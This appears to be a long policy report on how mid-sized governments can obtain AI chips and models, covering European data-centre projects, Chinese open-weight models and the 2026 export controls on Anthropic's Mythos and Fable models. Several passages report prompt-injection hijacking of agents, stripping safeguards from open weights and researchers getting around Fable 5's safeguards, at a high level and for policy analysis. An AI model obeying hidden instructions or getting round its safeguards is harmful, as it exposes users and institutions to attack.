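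European ownership has not made Nscale independent either. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of its contract value, according to its stock-exchange filing, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Nscale's Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). Only 25,000 of the 461,000 chips it has promised customers were active in August, and it lost $1.02 billion in six months on revenue of $140.6 million.

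Nscale is also building a site for ByteDance further south, at Glomfjord, which was six months behind schedule in October. Under the American rule on remote access, the seller will probably need a licence for the site's chips. TikTok's feed may well qualify for the exemption for recommender systems, but ByteDance's chatbots would not.

### Britain: an announcement without a site visit

Stargate UK was much smaller. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale planned 8,000 chips in north-east England, with room to grow to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). They announced it in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, alongside a technology agreement between the two governments and American companies' promises to invest £31 billion.

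OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* identified copyright as the main regulatory concern and suggested that wider uncertainties might be behind the decision.

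A rough calculation supports that suspicion. At 2,000 watts each, 8,000 chips draw 16 megawatts, or 140 million kilowatt-hours a year. If British electricity costs 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour than Norwegian, the difference is $28 million a year. The data centre would cost about $600 million on Epoch AI's typical figures, or $150 million a year over four years. Expensive power is a handicap, but it adds less than a fifth to the yearly cost. Copyright law matters most for training models, and OpenAI had presented Stargate UK mainly as a place to run them. OpenAI had also cut its total infrastructure plans from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. That made a small site in an expensive country an obvious thing to drop.

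Stargate UK may never have been very solid. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, reported that OpenAI had apparently not seen a key site before the announcement. 凤凰网's *英国"星际之门"项目被曝为"空头支票"，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same investigation, adds that officials rushed the companies into a partnership because the officials needed something to announce. Those claims come from unnamed people involved, who may want to shift the blame.

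In October Microsoft also left a separate Nscale project at Loughton, north-east of London, where it had agreed to lease computing power, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). The agreement between the governments is an informal memorandum, and talks on it have stalled over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). Britain is therefore under pressure to change its laws in return for investment that companies can cancel.

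### Germany and France: renting a model or owning one

In September 2025 SAP (2025) and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees that will run OpenAI's models on Delos Cloud. SAP plans to expand Delos to 4,000 AI chips. On the assumptions used earlier for the public advice service, that would be plenty for every German official to ask a few questions a day. But heavy use of AI agents by all of Germany's roughly five million public employees would take about 110,000 chips at the rate assumed earlier.

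The partners planned to launch the service in 2026, and it is unclear whether any ministry was using it by early December. The service protects data better than an ordinary Azure contract because a German company runs the servers, but it leaves Germany just as dependent on OpenAI for the model and on Microsoft for the underlying software.

France has its own model developer, Mistral AI, which three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025 by investing €1.3 billion. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a ministry can run them on its own machines. It trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 chips. Those chips would need about 390 days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that defines a frontier developer.

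Mistral is also building data centres. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 GB300 chips for a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, which it planned to open by mid-2026. A much larger campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, is a joint project of Mistral, Nvidia, the French state bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX. The partners plan 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, with the first part in service in 2028. At $38 million per megawatt, the whole campus would cost about $53 billion. No French or European investor has offered close to that sum for AI, so a project meant to make Europe more independent relies on money from Abu Dhabi, as well as chips from California.

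| | Stargate Norway | Stargate UK | OpenAI for Germany | Mistral's French sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nscale | Nscale was to build it | SAP, through Delos | Mistral at Bruyères; Mistral, MGX, Nvidia and Bpifrance at Fouju |
| Planned size | 230 megawatts | 8,000 chips, later 31,000 | 4,000 chips | 13,800 chips at Bruyères; 1.4 gigawatts at Fouju |
| Who supplies the models | Microsoft and its customers, including OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Mistral, and customers who bring their own |
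| Status in December 2026 | Delayed; under construction for Microsoft | Paused since April | Launch planned for 2026; use unconfirmed | Bruyères planned for mid-2026; Fouju for 2028 |

### The European Union's own computing power

The EU shares public supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed four or five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. Companies would build and run the sites, and the EU and national governments would share the cost in return for computing time. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest.

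EU governments adopted the legal basis for the gigafactory scheme in January 2026, but the competition to choose the sites, which the Commission had first promised for late 2025, was delayed. No gigafactory was operating in December 2026, and sites of this size take two years or more to build.

The Commission has also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits, and to set common rules on which cloud services public bodies may use for sensitive work. These rules could matter more to American suppliers than anything else in the plan. Amazon's sovereign cloud and Delos will both pass if the rules only require servers and staff in Europe, but Amazon's will fail, and Delos might too, if they require freedom from foreign law. The act was not in force in December 2026. The European Parliament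 and member governments usually take well over a year to agree on a law of this kind, so it is unlikely to apply before 2028.

Five gigafactories would have 500,000 chips and draw about one gigawatt. In October 2025 Anthropic signed a single contract with Google for more than one gigawatt, due to come into service during 2026. The €20 billion fund is about $23 billion, which Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in seven months at its third-quarter rate.

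The gigafactories would not need to match a frontier lab to run public services, though. At the rate assumed for heavy use of agents, 500,000 chips would serve more than 20 million officials, so the gigafactories could easily supply Europe's governments if they had good enough models to run. They could not also train models to compete with the American ones.

### Is European ownership worth its price?

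Those who want Europe to pay more for its own suppliers treat the extra cost as insurance. A European company running its own model on chips it already has can keep operating under an American sanctions order or export ban. A credible alternative also gives European buyers more leverage in negotiations with Microsoft. The extra cost is small in absolute terms. If a European provider charged 30% more for the advice service described earlier, the government would pay an extra $0.9 million a year.

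The European model's lower quality matters more than its price, however. If it handles 1% fewer requests well than the American one, the loss over a year equals three or four days without any service. If a cut-off from the American model would last a month before officials found a replacement, the chance of one each year would have to be about 12% to justify accepting the weaker model. With a 5% gap, the loss equals 18 days a year, and the chance would have to be about 60%.

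This arithmetic favors the American supplier because it treats all days as equal. A cut-off would probably come during a political crisis and disrupt many services at once, and a police force or hospital cannot make up for a bad month with slightly better service during the rest of the year. Protection against a cut-off seems worth buying even at a high price.

The case for buying American AI and adopting it quickly is that most of the gains come from using AI well, and waiting postpones them. Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, has argued that European sovereignty depends on talent and control of data, not on data centres, as Dobler (2026) reports in *Digitale Souveränität*. Klein has a commercial interest in this view, since SAP sells software that runs on American clouds, but his argument is sound for most office work. An official who drafts letters with an American model can switch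 to another model or go back to drafting by hand, whereas one who waits a year for a European equivalent loses a year of practice.

Adopting foreign AI quickly works only while it is easy to switch suppliers. A tax office that rebuilds its procedures around one company's AI agents may need years to leave. Europe can also adopt AI quickly without courting American data centres as Britain did. After Stargate UK stopped, British firms kept buying OpenAI's models over the internet.

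Governments would do better to divide their AI purchases by task. Courts, police, defence and hospitals have good reason to pay for European operators and models they can run themselves, and the rest of government can buy whatever works best. The sensitive share is small, so the extra cost is affordable, but European suppliers will get few orders unless governments commit to buying from them. France and Germany announced a joint project with Mistral and SAP in November 2025 to bring European AI into public administration. Germany pulled out in October 2026 and dropped the planned framework contract, according to *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* (Gerke, 2026).

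## Using Chinese models and chips

A government that wants a strong model under its own control will usually consider a Chinese one. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, though Mistral also publishes weights. Anyone can download the Chinese models without a contract or an export licence.

### What China offers

The main Chinese model families are Qwen from the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, DeepSeek from the company of the same name, Kimi from Moonshot AI, and GLM from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. Anyone can upload a model there, so the count is better evidence of programmers' interest than of government use.

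Chinese companies also sell online access to their models for far less than American labs charge. A ministry that buys this access sends its requests to a company that must assist the Chinese state's intelligence work under a 2017 law.

Beijing supports these exports with diplomacy. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, and in 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. These initiatives mostly offer training and a forum, while companies supply the products. Huawei leads a state-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

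### Running a Chinese model on a ministry's own servers

A ministry that wants to use Kimi K3 would first need to check its licence. Moonshot published the model's weights under a custom licence that lets others run it on their own machines, according to TechInformed. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

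The engineers then download the files. At one byte per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would take about six hours to download on a one-gigabit connection. Holding them in memory requires at least three servers with eight H200 chips each, while a Qwen model with 32 billion weights fits on a single chip. The engineers also install free software that loads the weights and handles requests, and they test the result before connecting it to anything important.

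The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It used a compressed version with 8 bits per weight instead of 16, apparently the version Z.ai serves to customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published test results to check its setup. A ministry could follow the same procedure on its own machines.

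The model runs offline from weights in the ministry's own storage. The ministry would keep its copy even if Beijing ordered Moonshot to withdraw the model or Washington ordered Hugging Face to delete it. Moonshot could sue over a breach of the licence but could not stop the model remotely. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would deprive the ministry of later versions.

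### How far behind the Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. It uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over time, and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

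Government testers have mostly found larger gaps. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only cyber skills.

| Tester | Model and release | What the tests cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
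| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General ability | 95 days at release |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

CAISI places models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI then finds the American model with the nearest score and compares dates.

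The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. CAISI keeps some of its tests secret so that developers cannot train on the questions. On one, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a secret test. Indexes built on public tests may therefore overstate how capable Chinese models are.

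Gaps in percentage points are even less reliable. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3%, the lowest on record. On CAISI's three school-level mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 was also within about three points of the best American model, because all the leading models score above 95%. An average that includes many easy tests will show a small gap.

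The evidence on whether the gap is growing is mixed. In May, Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 showed it widening. UK AISI found that the cyber gap, previously between 6 and 10 months, had narrowed. Three to six months is a fair summary for the best models on public sale, but American labs have stronger unreleased models.

A lag of that size would hardly matter to a tax-advice service, but it would matter to a cyber-defence agency. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in, running its own code on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The leading American models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in 20 on average.

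### Who has adopted them

Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, runs DeepSeek in its own data centre. In the Emirates, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think in September 2025, a reasoning model built on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. G42 had by then removed its Huawei equipment to satisfy the US government, but neither the government nor Microsoft appears to have objected to Qwen. In January 2026 the university released a new version built on its own model.

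Southeast Asian governments have used Chinese models to serve languages that American labs neglect. AI Singapore, a national research programme, based a version of its SEA-LION model on Qwen in November 2025 after building earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Weeks later Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration. In Malaysia, the company Zetrix used DeepSeek's technology for NurAI, a chatbot meant to follow Islamic principles.

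Pakistan has more reason than most countries to follow them. Its suppliers need American licences to sell it advanced chips, but it can download Qwen without permission, and the smaller versions run on hardware it can already buy.

### Huawei's chips

Foreign governments have been much slower to buy Chinese chips. In 2025 Huawei offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* reported no final deals. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI programme running on Ascend chips. Her office retracted the remarks, and Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

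In 2026 Huawei tried again, offering Egypt's government 2,008 chips, 1,408 for training models and 600 for running them, with construction to take 12 months. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, estimated that together they equal a few hundred top Nvidia chips and wrote that the deal would be the first confirmed export of Huawei's Ascend chips. The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, so Egypt benefited from Huawei's offer even if it buys American chips.

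Malaysia is considering Huawei's 910C chip for a $494 million national AI system, but as of September the government had not announced a decision (Wang 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). At Epoch AI's typical costs, the whole budget would pay for about 6,500 current Nvidia chips. If it chose Huawei, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have formally picked Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов (2026), in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report.

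Huawei has few chips to spare. Tom's Hardware reported that it aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, and that this would not meet demand. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, lacks the most advanced chip-printing machines, and export controls cut Huawei off from the latest South Korean and American memory. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at one site in Inner Mongolia, 80 times the Egyptian order. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%. It might still supply a few thousand chips to a government it wants as a showcase customer, but the buyer could struggle to get more later.

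A government that uses Chinese chips could also lose its American supplies. On 13 May 2025, the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US export rules. Anyone who knowingly uses an item made or exported in violation of those rules can also be liable. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that Huawei improperly obtained more than 2.9 million pieces of silicon from TSMC suitable for its Ascend 910B and 910C chips. A Malaysian ministry that bought the 910C might therefore own chips made in violation of US rules.

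No foreign government is known to have lost a licence this way, since none is known to have bought the chips. But the threat grew on 19 November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for sales to Malaysian buyers. Malaysia now has more reason to want a Chinese supplier, but Washington could easily punish it for choosing one by refusing licences. Buying from Huawei looks like a bad choice for most middle powers, because its chips are weaker and scarcer than the American chips they could lose. The risk is much smaller for a country that already cannot get American chips.

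### Censorship in the weights

Running a model locally keeps the user's data private but does not change what the model has learned. Chinese rules require public chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line, and developers train their models accordingly. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading party narratives as comparable American models. That November, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English.

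Political training can also affect tasks that have nothing to do with politics. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time, and about 27% when the request said the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. A government in dispute with Beijing should test for the same effect using its own place names.

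Further training removes much of the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 questions covering some 300 censored topics. The new version answered questions about Taiwan and the Tiananmen killings, and its reasoning scores barely changed. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Can Rager, Chris Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a compressed copy of a smaller version of Perplexity's model gave the Communist Party's answers again. Compression is the normal way to save money on chips, so a ministry should test the exact copy it intends to use.

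Refusals are easy to spot and train away, but a slanted summary of a trade dispute is harder to notice, and developers cannot train away a bias they have not found. Hidden bias matters for schools or a foreign ministry, but very little for sorting invoices.

### Misuse and hijacking

CAISI's evaluations also found weaker safeguards in Chinese models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions far more often than American models did. Kimi K3 also attempted attacks despite its safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can remove the remaining safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

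These weaknesses harm people whether or not their government uses the models. The House Homeland Security Committee describes autumn 2026 break-ins at several of South Korea's largest financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek in South Korean ministries would not have protected these institutions.

The danger for a ministry is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. In 2025 CAISI found that agents running on a DeepSeek model were about twelve times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American models. GLM-5.2 did much better a year later, when none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it. But when CAISI's software kept devising new attacks, it succeeded against GLM-5.2 sooner than against American closed models. An official could reasonably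 let GLM-5.2 summarise incoming mail, but not send payments based on what the mail says.

### Whether the evaluator had an interest

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports. President Trump's 2025 AI plan instructed it to test Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also uses secret tests to keep developers from cheating, which prevents outsiders from checking its work.

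CAISI's results look fairly sound. It published findings in GLM-5.2's favour, including its resistance to hijacking, and UK AISI's separate tests found a similar gap in cyber capabilities. Political pressure seems more likely to affect which results CAISI publishes. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship, and CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment contains none. According to a former State Department official writing in Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stalled inside the government. A middle power that relies on these evaluations may therefore be missing the results it most needs.

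### Does using Chinese models create dependence?

CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage and brings Party ideology and security flaws into foreign systems, even if Beijing takes no further action. The House committee compares the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. Models may be harder to trace than equipment because companies adapt and rename them, and replacing one can take months.

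A Chinese model is easier to replace than Chinese telephone equipment because a ministry can run the model and its replacement side by side on the same Nvidia chips. Dependence grows if the ministry retrains the model on its own records and builds many services around its behavior. An American model creates the same dependence, and its supplier can also switch it off.

A ministry that worries about censorship in Chinese models could now run an American one on its own servers instead. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026. Raschka places Ergo 177 days behind the best American closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, so the ministry would be using a model about three months less advanced than Kimi.

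## Obtaining the most capable restricted models

Ergo and Kimi trail the best closed models on public sale, which in turn trail the strongest models American labs have. Since April 2026 Anthropic has reserved one family of models, Claude Mythos, for organisations it has vetted, and the American government has played a growing part in choosing those organisations. A foreign government that wants such a model has to become a "trusted partner", the usual term for a government, agency or company allowed to use a model that the public cannot buy.

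### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its skill at breaking into computers. Most large programs contain mistakes, and some, known as vulnerabilities, let an outsider take control of the machine. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Finding a vulnerability takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so a lab cannot easily remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one.

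Anthropic gave defenders a head start through a scheme called Project Glasswing. In April it let about 50 organisations use an early version of the model, Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The American government had its own reason to take the model seriously, because in one official test the model found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

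On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The new organisations include power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many suppliers whose software other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

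Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Financial Times named 14, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of these are among the twenty middle powers that Schwab and colleagues name. The newspaper's list is incomplete, but it includes no country in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia or the Gulf, where the Emirates got licence-free chips for its ministries a month later.

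Glasswing admits organisations rather than countries. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a small number of Indian organisations had joined and that nobody had disclosed which. An Indian ministry might not know whether its electricity supplier was using Mythos. It would still benefit if its software suppliers were members, since they can fix their products for all customers. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the best cyber tools, and Glasswing's 200 members are at most one in a thousand of those.

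### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which anyone could buy, was the same model with much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic made these checks strict enough to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, a condition that some ministries with confidential files could not accept.

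Because the two versions were the same model, only the safeguards kept Mythos's capabilities from the public. Amazon researchers found a way around some of them, and the company told the government. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Anthropic had resisted.

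On Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, that evening. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, noted that this was the first American export control on a specific AI model.

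Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Customers who used it through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, as most European governments would, waited somewhat longer. Foreign Glasswing partners were last in line for Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government when it announced the end of the controls.

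### Why Anthropic could not sort users by nationality

The order restricted access by citizenship and immigration status, not location. Under the export rules, a French engineer on a work visa in Chicago counts as a foreign national, but one with permanent residence does not. An American working in Lyon could use Fable 5, but a French colleague there could not.

An AI company usually has a user's email address, a rough location from the internet connection, and perhaps a payment card, but it cannot work out nationality from these. Business users are harder to identify, because a company's software may send thousands of employees' requests through one account without identifying who typed them. If the company buys the model from Amazon, Anthropic would have to ask Amazon, which would have to ask the company, which would have to check its staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends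 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that even automated tools could put them in breach if foreign staff used them.

Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses within hours, but foreigners inside the United States would still have had access, and a mistake could have brought criminal penalties. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since American customers lost access too, but Anthropic had no quick way to comply while keeping the models on.

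Lutnick's 26 June letter avoided the need to check users' nationality by listing approved organisations, which could let their foreign employees use Mythos 5. This works for a hundred vetted institutions but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick acted through a letter to a single company, as BIS had for Nvidia's H20 chip. He cited two provisions, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that neither settles the legal question. One covers military-intelligence uses by countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it does little to explain a ban on Canadians. The other lets the government put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This provision fits better, but it applies only if something is exported.

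Anthropic did not obviously export anything, because the weights stayed on its servers and customers received only answers. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released, which normally means that the foreigner gets to see something like source code. BIS decided in 2016 that potential access does not count as a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

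The government could answer that a model's replies give some of the technology away. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation that Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of using. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also slowly reconstruct source code from ordinary finished software, yet giving that software to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the same rule.

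The Commerce Department's legal position looks weak, but no court is known to have ruled on it. An American company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, and the government dropped the controls a week later, which may make the case moot. The legal doubts offer foreign customers little reassurance, because Anthropic obeyed the order within hours despite objecting to it, and a lawsuit would have taken months.

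### The government's reason and Anthropic's answer

The administration said it feared that hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards. That fear was reasonable on the evening of 12 June. Officials had a report from a serious company, and they could not know within a few hours whether it described a minor gap in the safeguards or a way for any paying customer to get Mythos 5's capabilities from Fable 5.

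Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the problem narrow. It said that every lab's safeguards have similar gaps and that applying this standard to all of them would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. If so, the order denied allied governments a capability they could have gotten by downloading a free Chinese model.

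Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion and supplied most of the public detail. The government's actions support the conclusion to some extent, since Lutnick restored Fable 5 after Anthropic added a new check that Anthropic says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The company also reported that CAISI's testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

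The order was also poorly targeted, because the danger had little to do with nationality. An American criminal could have misused Fable 5 as easily as a Belgian one. A ban on foreigners made sense only if officials wanted to stop the model altogether and the ban was the fastest legal way to do it.

The company's relations with the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" in February after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A foreign buyer could reasonably wonder whether a company on better terms with the administration would have received the same letter, and OpenAI's experience suggests that such a company might have received a more politely worded one.

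### What customers abroad lost

Most of them lost little in practice. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any ministry could have built a service around it. Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. The main problem was software that automatically called the newest model and stopped working when that model became unavailable.

The loss was greater for defenders who had been counting on Mythos. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version, while ENISA, the European Union agency that helps 27 governments defend their networks, lost access. A similar order against a model that hospitals and tax offices had used for two years would do far more damage, so governments now have to plan for one.

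### From labs' lists to the government's list

President Trump had already set up a gentler system through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, runs secret tests of models' cyber skills, and its director decides which models are "covered frontier models".

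A developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and under its terms the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for releasing models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to require licences for two models.

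Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the arrangement as formally voluntary, but much of the debate since has been about whether companies can refuse in practice. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview before putting it on general sale in July. The administration had asked for this staged release, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". After the Anthropic letter, a company could hardly treat such a request as optional.

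The CNBC report of 17 July went further, citing two people familiar with the matter who said the administration now dictated which companies could use the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, required government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases. This does not fully contradict the claim, because the government could leave the release to the company and still control the list of early users.

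At the G7 summit in Evian, which opened three days after the shutdown, several allied governments talked to Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. A diplomatic source quoted in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* (Reuters, published in the Jerusalem Post) said the partners could be countries or companies. The European Union was trying to get access to Mythos so that it could study the model. The talks produced no public list of partners and no published rules, and the first organisations Lutnick approved, ten days later, were American.

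By the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, European allies were openly frustrated. They wanted Mythos for defence, while American agencies were already testing it for cyber defence and espionage. Only a few countries, including Britain, had initially been allowed to evaluate it. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that allies can use any capability adversaries can, provided they move first. Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention the subject. That suited Washington, which had more to gain from dealing with each ally separately.

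Even Britain's early access became less certain in September, when the White House wanted to review new models before the AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

### How to get on a list

No government has published an application form. The reports suggest a likely route for an organisation such as a Brazilian electricity company or a German cyber agency. It would first approach a lab and show that it defends important systems, can act on what the model finds and can keep its accounts secure. Anthropic's published standard for Glasswing, that a successful attack could be catastrophic, is the best guide to whom Anthropic would accept. If the lab agreed, it would submit the applicant's name to American officials. Meanwhile, the applicant's embassy would raise the case with the Commerce Department or the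 White House, as the G7 governments did. Once approved, the organisation would have only API access, which the lab could end at any time.

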